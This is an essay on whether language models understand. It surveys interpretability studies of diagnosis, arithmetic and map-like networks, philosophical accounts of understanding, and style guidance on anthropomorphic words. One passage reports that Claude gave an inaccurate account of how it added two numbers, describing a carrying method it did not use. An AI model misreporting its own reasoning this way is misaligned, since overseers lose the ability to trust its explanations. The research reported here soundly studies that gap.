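In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom worth asking about. Its first choice was visual disturbances and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

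The graph shows that the model reached these symptoms through the diagnosis, although it could have linked them directly to the words of the prompt, because they often occur together in medical text. The pregnancy and the blood pressure, more than the other symptoms, activated features for preeclampsia, although that word was not in the prompt. These features then activated others for further signs of the disease. Features for an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the bile system, were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

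This is good evidence that a diagnosis produced the answer, but the case came straight from a textbook. Another graph, for a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, was harder to interpret. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were sensibly connected to his symptoms, but features for another heart condition also favoured this answer, and almost none of his symptoms had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses. They warn against relying on such methods to trust medical answers without an expert.

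The method is also relevant to the argument that a system trained to predict the next token can do nothing more. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the next line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing those features altered the probabilities for that line's last word. The researchers found planned words of this kind in about half the poems they examined.

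### How three networks add

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ended in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is sound, but the model used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. This mismatch is a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's proposal to give a model credit for a procedure it supplies.

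The model also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 outside sums. The feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

The best-understood case is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The researchers used 113 positions instead of 12 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

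Nanda and colleagues found a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out a procedure. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles, so that going past a full turn automatically starts the count again. To find the answer to a + b, it in effect gives every candidate c a score:

s(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each value of k gives a circle that turns at a different speed. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. With a second circle at, say, k = 30, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one scores 1.90. Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the circuit to confirm that the network relied on it. By Friedman's standard this is progress in understanding, because one procedure has replaced thousands of separate facts.

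Findings about a network that only does addition may not apply to a general language model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) therefore studied one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked it, for example, which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 14, and converts 14 to February. It doesn't find the answer by moving six places around a circle of months, even though it represents the months in a circle.

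To test this, the researchers copied part of the internal state from a question about months into an unrelated sum. In more than 60% of cases the model then gave the number they expected, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never named a month. They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

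Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Kitcher's account of understanding requires this kind of common pattern. The experiment also showed where Llama went wrong on some questions. It gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", but in 63% of the tests on questions it got wrong, its internal state contained the right sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right answer. Feucht and colleagues did not find out how the conversion works, and they studied only addition questions in one model.

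### The street map of Manhattan

Different accounts of understanding lead to opposite conclusions about the taxi model, and researchers have since begun a more specific dispute about it. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, destination and turns so far. The training data contained no map. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but when the researchers drew the streets that the model's routes implied, many were impossible. Some ran east although they were labelled north-west, and others passed over the streets between their two ends.

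Vafa and colleagues checked whether occasional slips could explain this. They took correct routes, added random errors at the same rate as the model's, and redrew the map, which was much closer to the real one. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability. When they replaced three quarters of the turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

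Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the most accurate of these networks, which had learned from random routes, and found a feature for almost every intersection. To test whether the network used these features, they edited its state so that the taxi seemed to be at a different intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the feature of a random intersection. Their probe also correctly predicted which intersection a turn would lead to for 89% of legal turns at intersections left out of its training. A separate part of the network's state indicated the direction of the destination.

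They attribute the errors to how the network tracks its position. It stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions. If the signal for the true position becomes weak, a different intersection can become more active, and the network may output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mostly on long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training. Training routes typically started nine moves from the destination, compared with 32 for test routes. This explanation is also consistent with Vafa and colleagues' check, because a driver who mistakes one corner for another makes patterned errors rather than random ones.

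When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, the share of successful routes rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Poor position tracking therefore causes some of the errors, but more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed with the stronger signal.

Their finding also does not extend to the networks that had learned from efficient routes.

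| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where editing the position usually worked | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with variations for traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| Random | 99.6% | 94.0% | 63.1% |

For the first two networks, Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right. For the third, much of the disagreement is about what it means to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered the map if it can produce all the valid routes and no others. This definition depends only on outputs, so nothing found inside the network could change their conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and uses, and they recommend studying how it does this instead of asking whether it "has" a world model. A passenger who needs to get home during roadworks has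 more reason to care whether the model produces valid routes, while an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know what it represents and uses.

### Concepts, facts and principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts such findings into three tiers of understanding, each depending on a different kind of internal structure.

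*Conceptual understanding* requires features that connect different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses are only to that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text that identified it as the bridge.

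Xu, Zhang and colleagues offer weaker support for this tier in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). They gave models descriptions and asked for the word each one described. As LLaMA3-70B received more worked examples, the similarities between its internal states for different concepts settled into a stable arrangement. Models with a similar arrangement tended to do better on other language and reasoning tests, but this correlation doesn't show that the arrangement causes the better results.

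*State-of-the-world understanding* requires a model to connect features in ways that match the facts, such as linking Michael Jordan with basketball, and to keep track of changes. The Othello board seems to be an example.

*Principled understanding* requires a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts, as in modular addition.

A model can reach different tiers on different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz think that simpler methods, such as memorised passages and rough rules, continue to operate alongside the higher tiers.

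### Many mechanisms at once

In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann use the term "polyphony" for this condition, in which many parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability produce a model's outputs. They find it at three levels.

- **Features.** The "preeclampsia feature" is really a group of features with slightly different meanings.
- **Connections.** Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas, but also by a direct shortcut from Dallas. The longer route still mattered, because the answer became "Sacramento" when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones.
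- **Circuits.** Xi Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task by itself, each time discouraging the search from reusing connections. They found several circuits with little overlap.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that polyphony makes two common inferences unsafe. The first is the *localisation fallacy*. Suppose researchers find that Llama's 28 neurons are inactive for some sum. They can't conclude from this that the model is not really adding, because another circuit may be doing the addition.

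The second is the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*. An example is concluding that Claude does not understand addition because it reached 95 partly by a rough estimate. That conclusion could be reasonable about a pupil who only guessed, but Claude combines the estimate with the last digit from the other route to get the exact answer.

Good performance can also mislead people about how a model does a task. Leon Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive. It did so reliably, but partly by relying on actors' names that happened to go with positive or negative reviews. Swapping a name often reversed the model's answer.

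### Sound circuitry in control

Under the definition Queloz and Beckmann propose, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from *sound circuitry* for the task. Sound circuitry is a combination of features, connections and circuits that matches the parts of the subject relevant to the task, and does so not by accident. It must also use this match in a way that would reliably produce correct answers if the circuitry determined the output.

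Four conditions follow, and each can fail separately.

| The sound circuitry must be | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Present | The taxi network trained on shortest routes shows little sign of a street map |
| Recruited | Some of Llama-3's arithmetic mechanisms respond only to numbers in a certain range |
| Recruited correctly | The taxi network trained on random routes uses a good map but mistakes its position |
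| In control of the output | A model tends to reject a valid argument because other mechanisms respond to its implausible premises |

The circuitry can differ from case to case, and its individual parts can be unreliable. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding (how accurate and general the circuitry is) from its *hold* (how dependably that circuitry activates and determines the answer). A model with shallow understanding and a firm hold can get the same test score as one with deep understanding and a weak hold. The model with shallow understanding needs better circuitry, which may take much more training, while the other may only need help using the circuitry it has.

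Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on the car-wash question seem to come from a weak hold, because Jo's instruction prevented most of them without adding any facts about the car. Only examining the model's internals could confirm this. The rhyme that GPT-4o wrote and then rejected could have the same explanation.

The definition gives researchers something to look for, and it fits the causal account of construct validity, on which a test is valid only if the capacity it is meant to measure produces the scores. But it makes a lack of understanding hard to establish by examining a model's internals, because the model may always contain a suitable circuit that researchers haven't found. In practice, people would have to infer a lack of understanding from a model's unreliable answers, even though the definition was meant to look past answers to what produces them.

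### Larger models, partial graphs and new maps

Most of this evidence comes from networks much smaller than the models people now consult. Larger networks have more room to memorise and are too complex to trace in full. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the small networks prove what this kind of system can do, and that larger ones, if anything, tend to generalise better. One proposed reason is that the extra capacity leaves room for circuits that handle rare tasks. But Queloz and Beckmann accept that a network able to form a general procedure may not form one, or may not rely on it if it does. A doctor consulting a model in 2026 therefore learns little about its answer from a textbook case in a 2024 model.

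The reconstructions are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these graphs cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published their successes, which probably makes the models look tidier than they are. Anthropic adds that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. A patient's full medical history would take far more. Queloz and Beckmann think that partial evidence about a specific type of task, combined with tests on new and reworded cases, can still be enough.

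Yetman's conditions address another objection, that a model might contain a map without using it. The edits to the Othello and taxi networks are strong evidence that these networks use their maps. Wu accepts that evidence and asks what else it supports.

In Wu's example, two systems have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both then receive enough reports about a new set of passages to determine which of the 15 possible connections between the places exist. One system draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference, because both systems answer all of them identically.

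The same gap exists in the real cases. The modular addition circuit explains why the network can add pairs it has never seen, but it does not show whether the finished network could work out a different operation from a few examples. Whether failing to do so would count against understanding depends on what the network is supposed to understand. A taxi driver can understand Manhattan's streets without being able to survey Boston, but a cartographer who could not map an unfamiliar town would understand mapmaking poorly.

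Wu also distinguishes between learning a rule from a full statement of it and inferring the rule from examples. A model might apply a new law on late delivery perfectly once someone states it, but be unable to infer it from court judgments.

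## Whether the word can be dropped

Two lawyers could agree on a model's test results, its typical errors and much of how it produces its answers, and still disagree about whether it understands contract law. They may disagree about the model, or only about what "understands" means.

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out whether the word "understand" can be dropped. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. In his opening example, from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree always stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have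 nothing left to argue about.

Most cases are less tidy, so Chalmers recommends a procedure:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and not just verbally. It must be part of the original dispute, so that agreeing on it would lead them to agree on the original question too.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

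The one exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. An essay on the website Read the Sequences suggests a similar exercise for "artificial intelligence", in which people describe what they expect to see without using the term.

Asha and Ben can now no longer say "understands", "grasps" or "comprehends". They might still disagree about any of these claims.

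| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The model would do equally well on leases | A test on leases |
| One general procedure produces its answers, rather than many local rules | Experiments on its internal states |
| Its word "delivery" refers to deliveries | A theory of reference, which may require banning "refers" as well |
| It has experiences when it processes a contract | No agreed test exists |
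| Clients can safely use it without a lawyer | Evidence about its errors, and a decision about acceptable risk |
| English speakers would say that it understands | A study of how people use the word |

Suppose Asha says a model understands because she expects it to cope with leases, and Ben says it doesn't because he expects it to fail. They could drop the word and settle their dispute by testing the model on leases. If they disagree about whether the model has experiences, they might be unable to say what they disagree about without the words "experience" and "conscious", which may make this a case of vocabulary exhaustion. If they disagree only about whether the word "understand" applies, Chalmers would set the dispute aside unless they were interested in the English language for its own sake.

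Another pair of lawyers might have a purely verbal dispute. One uses "understands" to mean that the model scores well and almost never gives a ridiculous answer, while the other uses it to mean that a single general procedure produces the model's answers. Chalmers would have them write "understands₁" and "understands₂". If they agree that the model understands₁ contract law, and that nobody has checked whether it understands₂ it, they have nothing left to dispute. Agreement can also be purely verbal. In the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, each respondent used their own definition of "understand", so two people who both answered yes may have agreed on very little.

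Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal implies that people should declare it over. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that this charge carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, because it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. Nobody could meet that burden for the debate about language models as a whole, because most of the claims in the table are about something other than the word "understand".

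Words can also matter in themselves. Chalmers mentions contracts, laws and terms with strong associations, such as "torture". If a firm advertises "a system that understands contract law", a court may have to decide what the firm promised.

### Names for what people hope a program does

The main reason to avoid "understands" is its associations. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) attacks what it calls wishful mnemonics. A summary in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes these as names for what programmers would like a program to do rather than what it does. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". He says the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it carries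 out part of understanding.

*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes McDermott's other example, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between the labels "happiness" and "state of mind". If a programmer renames the second label "G1073", the program works exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain anything about happiness.

Nobody writes a program loop named "UNDERSTAND" for a language model, because training sets the weights, but people still name the tests. If the General Language Understanding Evaluation had been called G0034, the news in 2019 would have been that language models had passed the human baseline on G0034, and readers would have had to ask what the tasks were.

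Researchers also name the parts they find inside a model, and some of these names pass McDermott's test. If Lindsey and colleagues had called their preeclampsia feature "F7", it would still have become active in response to a pregnancy with high blood pressure, and suppressing it would still have changed the model's answer. The test therefore counts against a name borrowed from human thought only when no such evidence supports it.

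### Advice on what to write instead

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) focuses more on everyday words like "knows" and "believes". People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, which is harmless because nobody takes it literally. When they say that a chatbot "knows" something, they may forget that they are speaking loosely.

In Shanahan's example, Alice asks both Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". Bob knows who is asking and why, and he could look at a map or argue the point. None of this is true of the chatbot. Its model predicts that "Burundi" is a likely next word, which Shanahan distinguishes from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" does not amount to knowing anything about twinkling.

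In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that some readers were wrong to take this to mean that a language model is only a predictor of words. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them, even where it would be for a person who gave the same answer. Queloz and Beckmann list him among the deflationists, but he says he did not intend to support deflationary views of what the models can do.

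He also thinks that less caution is needed as systems gain abilities. In his view, the word "belief" applies most naturally when someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and changes what they say. A chatbot limited to text cannot do this. A system that takes in pictures, searches the web or controls a robot comes closer, as does one that checks a carrier's records to find out when goods arrived. Many systems can now do such things, so his argument supports less caution today than it did in 2022.

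The Associated Press gives journalists a stricter rule, which Meir announced in 2023 in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The AP Stylebook's *AI* guide advises against language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, because the systems "do not have thoughts or feelings". A modest inflationist, who thinks that models have beliefs in an undemanding sense, would dispute that reason. Mignon Fogarty (Grammar Girl) gives a better one in PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*. The output sounds so human that people misunderstand how the systems work, which is a reason for care even if the models do have beliefs.

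The rule is hard to keep. The same entries describe tools like ChatGPT as having "a strong command of human language", which comes close to saying that they understand it. Garance Burke, who led the work on the guidance, spoke about what "the model knows" in an interview with the Reuters Institute. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the stylebook added an entry on AI agents, which it describes as systems designed to act autonomously on someone's behalf.

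Tech Policy Press' *choosing our words carefully* describes a research centre that goes further and avoids even "artificial intelligence". Its writers aim to name the specific technology and to attribute agency only to the people who build and use it. An example that follows this advice is "The firm used a language model to check its contracts". This wording makes clear who is responsible, but readers still need to know how well the checks went.

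The word "understands" may lead readers to infer abilities that nobody tested. Someone who hears that a colleague understands contract law expects the colleague to be able to draft a clause, explain it to a client, and notice when the client's story is inconsistent. A test made up only of questions about whether sellers broke their contracts measures none of these abilities.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites evidence that human-like descriptions have become more common in computer science papers and that news coverage amplifies them. It also cites studies which found that human-like cues in a system's interface change how people judge its accuracy and risk. None of this evidence isolates the effect of the word "understands", so the size of the danger is unknown.

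Lin also finds errors in claims that understate what language models can do. Two publishers' policies state that the models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing, and would rather ask which tasks a system can do and how reliably. Replacing "understands" with "autocompletes" would therefore still give a misleading impression.

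### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann argue that avoiding the word achieves little, because anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model will need the same concept under another name. Their example is a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case and receives an intriguing diagnosis. Their argument has six steps:

1. The doctor has to decide how far to trust this diagnosis.
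2. A mathematical description of the model will not help her, because it applies equally to good and bad answers.
3. The model's past results are not enough, because it may have achieved them through shortcuts that fail in this case.
4. She therefore has to ask about something that persists from case to case, which is the process that produces the answers.
5. The properties of this process that would justify trust are the ones that philosophers use to explain understanding.
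6. So any vocabulary that meets her need reintroduces the concept of understanding, or a recognisable descendant of it.

The second step is compatible with the model being a mathematical function. A complete description of its calculations would determine which procedure it uses, but the doctor could not work out the procedure from that description. If she called everything the model does "pattern-matching", she would still have to distinguish pattern-matching based on the causes of a disease from pattern-matching based on which words often appear together.

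An example with invented numbers supports the third step. Suppose that 90% of the cases in a medical benchmark are typical and 10% are unusual, and that the model gets 99% of the typical ones right but only 60% of the unusual ones. Its score is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.95

The doctor asked for help because her case is unusual, so the 95% is far too optimistic for her. She could look for the model's results on similar cases instead. Queloz and Beckmann reply that which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. A patient's recent trip abroad may be crucial if the illness is an infection and irrelevant otherwise.

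The fifth step is to go through the questions the doctor might ask about the process. The first is whether the answer would change if the cause of the illness were different, which is what causal accounts such as Woodward's address. The second is whether the model would still succeed if the case were described differently or were new in some important way, which Hills's list of abilities covers. The third is whether the diagnosis fits the model's output about the course and treatment of the disease. Kvanvig and Elgin emphasise such connections. The fourth is whether the model has found a rule that covers many cases. Friedman and Kitcher tie understanding to explaining many cases with few rules.

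Freeborn's view that disputes about memorisation and extrapolation are proxies for a dispute about understanding gives the argument some independent support.

### Replies open to a deflationist

A deflationist can answer that reliability within a stated range is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers explained how it relieves pain. They relied on what had happened to earlier patients. The doctor with the puzzling case could do the same if she chose a group of patients she could identify without knowing the disease. For example, she could check how often the model was right about patients at her hospital whose illness baffled the staff for a week but was later diagnosed.

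The third step is therefore too strong as it stands, but this reply needs plenty of cases. If the hospital has had only 20 such patients and the model was right about all of them, the doctor can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

Evidence about the process would be most valuable here, but it is scarce. Even Lindsey and colleagues could not tell how Claude 3.5 Haiku had weighed two diagnoses in one of the cases they studied, and no doctor has an analysis like theirs for her own patient. A doctor would probably order a test that can confirm or exclude the disease the model suggested. She could then use the suggestion without deciding how far to trust the model.

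Queloz and Beckmann could reply that even a statement of reliability relies on the concept of understanding, since somebody had to know which changes in the contract-law test should alter the answer and which should not. But the lawyers who designed the test knew that, and reporting the results does not attribute their knowledge to the model. If the firm wants to use the model for leases without a new test, however, it has to assume that whatever worked for sales contracts will work for leases, which is an assumption about how the model reaches its answers.

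The deflationist can next argue that such an assumption is not about understanding, since two different concepts can support some of the same inferences. Nineteenth-century engineers built brass machines to predict tides. Each wheel turned at the rate of one regular influence of the Moon or the Sun, and the machine added the motions together. A harbourmaster could trust its prediction for a date it had never been set to, because its parts matched the rhythms that drive the tides. Queloz and Beckmann want "understanding" to mark this kind of link between structure and trust. Yet few people would say the machine understood the tides, so either it had a very narrow understanding or the link is not enough for understanding.

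Queloz and Beckmann try to avoid this objection by saying that it doesn't matter whether such inferences define a concept, because these inferences are what the debate is about. That is true of people who argue over whether a model is "parroting" medical language. It is much less true of Searle, who came to present the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness, or of Bender and Koller, who are concerned with communicative intent. Searle, Bender and Koller could accept every distinction the doctor needs and still consistently deny that the model understands.

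One good use of the word "understand" does not justify its other uses. A doctor who says a colleague understands a disease also expects the colleague to be able to explain it to the patient, recognise a mistake and take responsibility for the advice. The argument for applying the word to a model does not support all these expectations.

Queloz and Beckmann largely agree. They consider the inherited concept of understanding unfit for language models and want to preserve some of its connections, add others and cut the rest. For example, they would no longer assume that a model that can explain a procedure can also carry it out. Their argument therefore supports replacing the concept, but leaves open whether the replacement should keep the old name.

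By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a model understands when its output comes from sound circuitry. They explain "understands" in terms of features, connections and circuits, which can be described without mental vocabulary, so a deflationist could use the explanation and leave out the word. If Queloz and Beckmann replied that this is still understanding, the two sides would disagree only about what to call it, and by Chalmers's test that dispute is verbal. Chalmers recommends asking which roles a term should play, and then what can play them. For the doctor, the role is to guide trust, and sound circuitry can do that whether or not it is called understanding.

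### Qualified, redefined and restricted uses

Several writers keep the word "understand" but change how they use it. Suppose the firm's model passes its test and a newspaper runs the headline "AI understands contract law, study finds." An editor could rewrite the headline to match any of these writers' uses of the word.

| Approach | Rewritten claim | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the word | "AI model averages over 80% in a test of 3,000 sales contracts, with no absurd answers" | Readers learn what happened | They get no guidance about other contracts |
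| Add a qualifier | "AI model has functional understanding of sales contracts" | The claim seems not to be about experience | Readers have to guess what "functional" means |
| Redefine the word | "AI model understands sales contracts, meaning that sound internal mechanisms produce its answers" | The claim explains why the model might handle new cases | The test provides no evidence for it |
| State the object and range | "AI model understands sales contracts well enough to spot breaches; other contracts untested" | The claim is short and has clear limits | Readers may still expect the model to explain or draft contracts |

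The qualifier "functional" has more than one meaning. Lin contrasts functional with human-like understanding, and recommends describing abilities in functional terms without treating fluency as a sign of beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Stanovsky require functional understanding to match a human expert's performance. Lawyers marked the answers in the firm's test, but none took it themselves, so there are no expert scores to compare with the model's. The second headline is therefore reasonable in Lin's sense but unsupported in Goldstein and Stanovsky's.

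A redefinition avoids that ambiguity, at least for people who have read it. Freeborn states that his "systematic understanding" is not an analysis of the ordinary word, and researchers who accept his conditions can disagree productively about whether a particular network meets them. But most newspaper readers will take the word in its ordinary sense. A redefinition that concerns a model's internals also requires evidence that almost no benchmark provides, so the firm would have to commission a separate investigation before anyone could print the third headline.

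Stating the object and range requires no new theory. "Well enough to spot breaches" ties the claim to a task, and the second half of the headline gives the limits of the evidence. Queloz and Beckmann also want attributions to specify a task and a range of cases, but they would still take the claim to be about the model's internals. Someone who reads the headline in their sense will therefore think the test established more than it did.

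People also shorten headlines as they repeat them. "AI model understands sales contracts well enough to spot breaches" easily becomes "AI understands contracts", which repeats the original claim. The version without "understands" might become "AI spots broken contracts", which leaves out the range and the score but still names the task that the firm tested.
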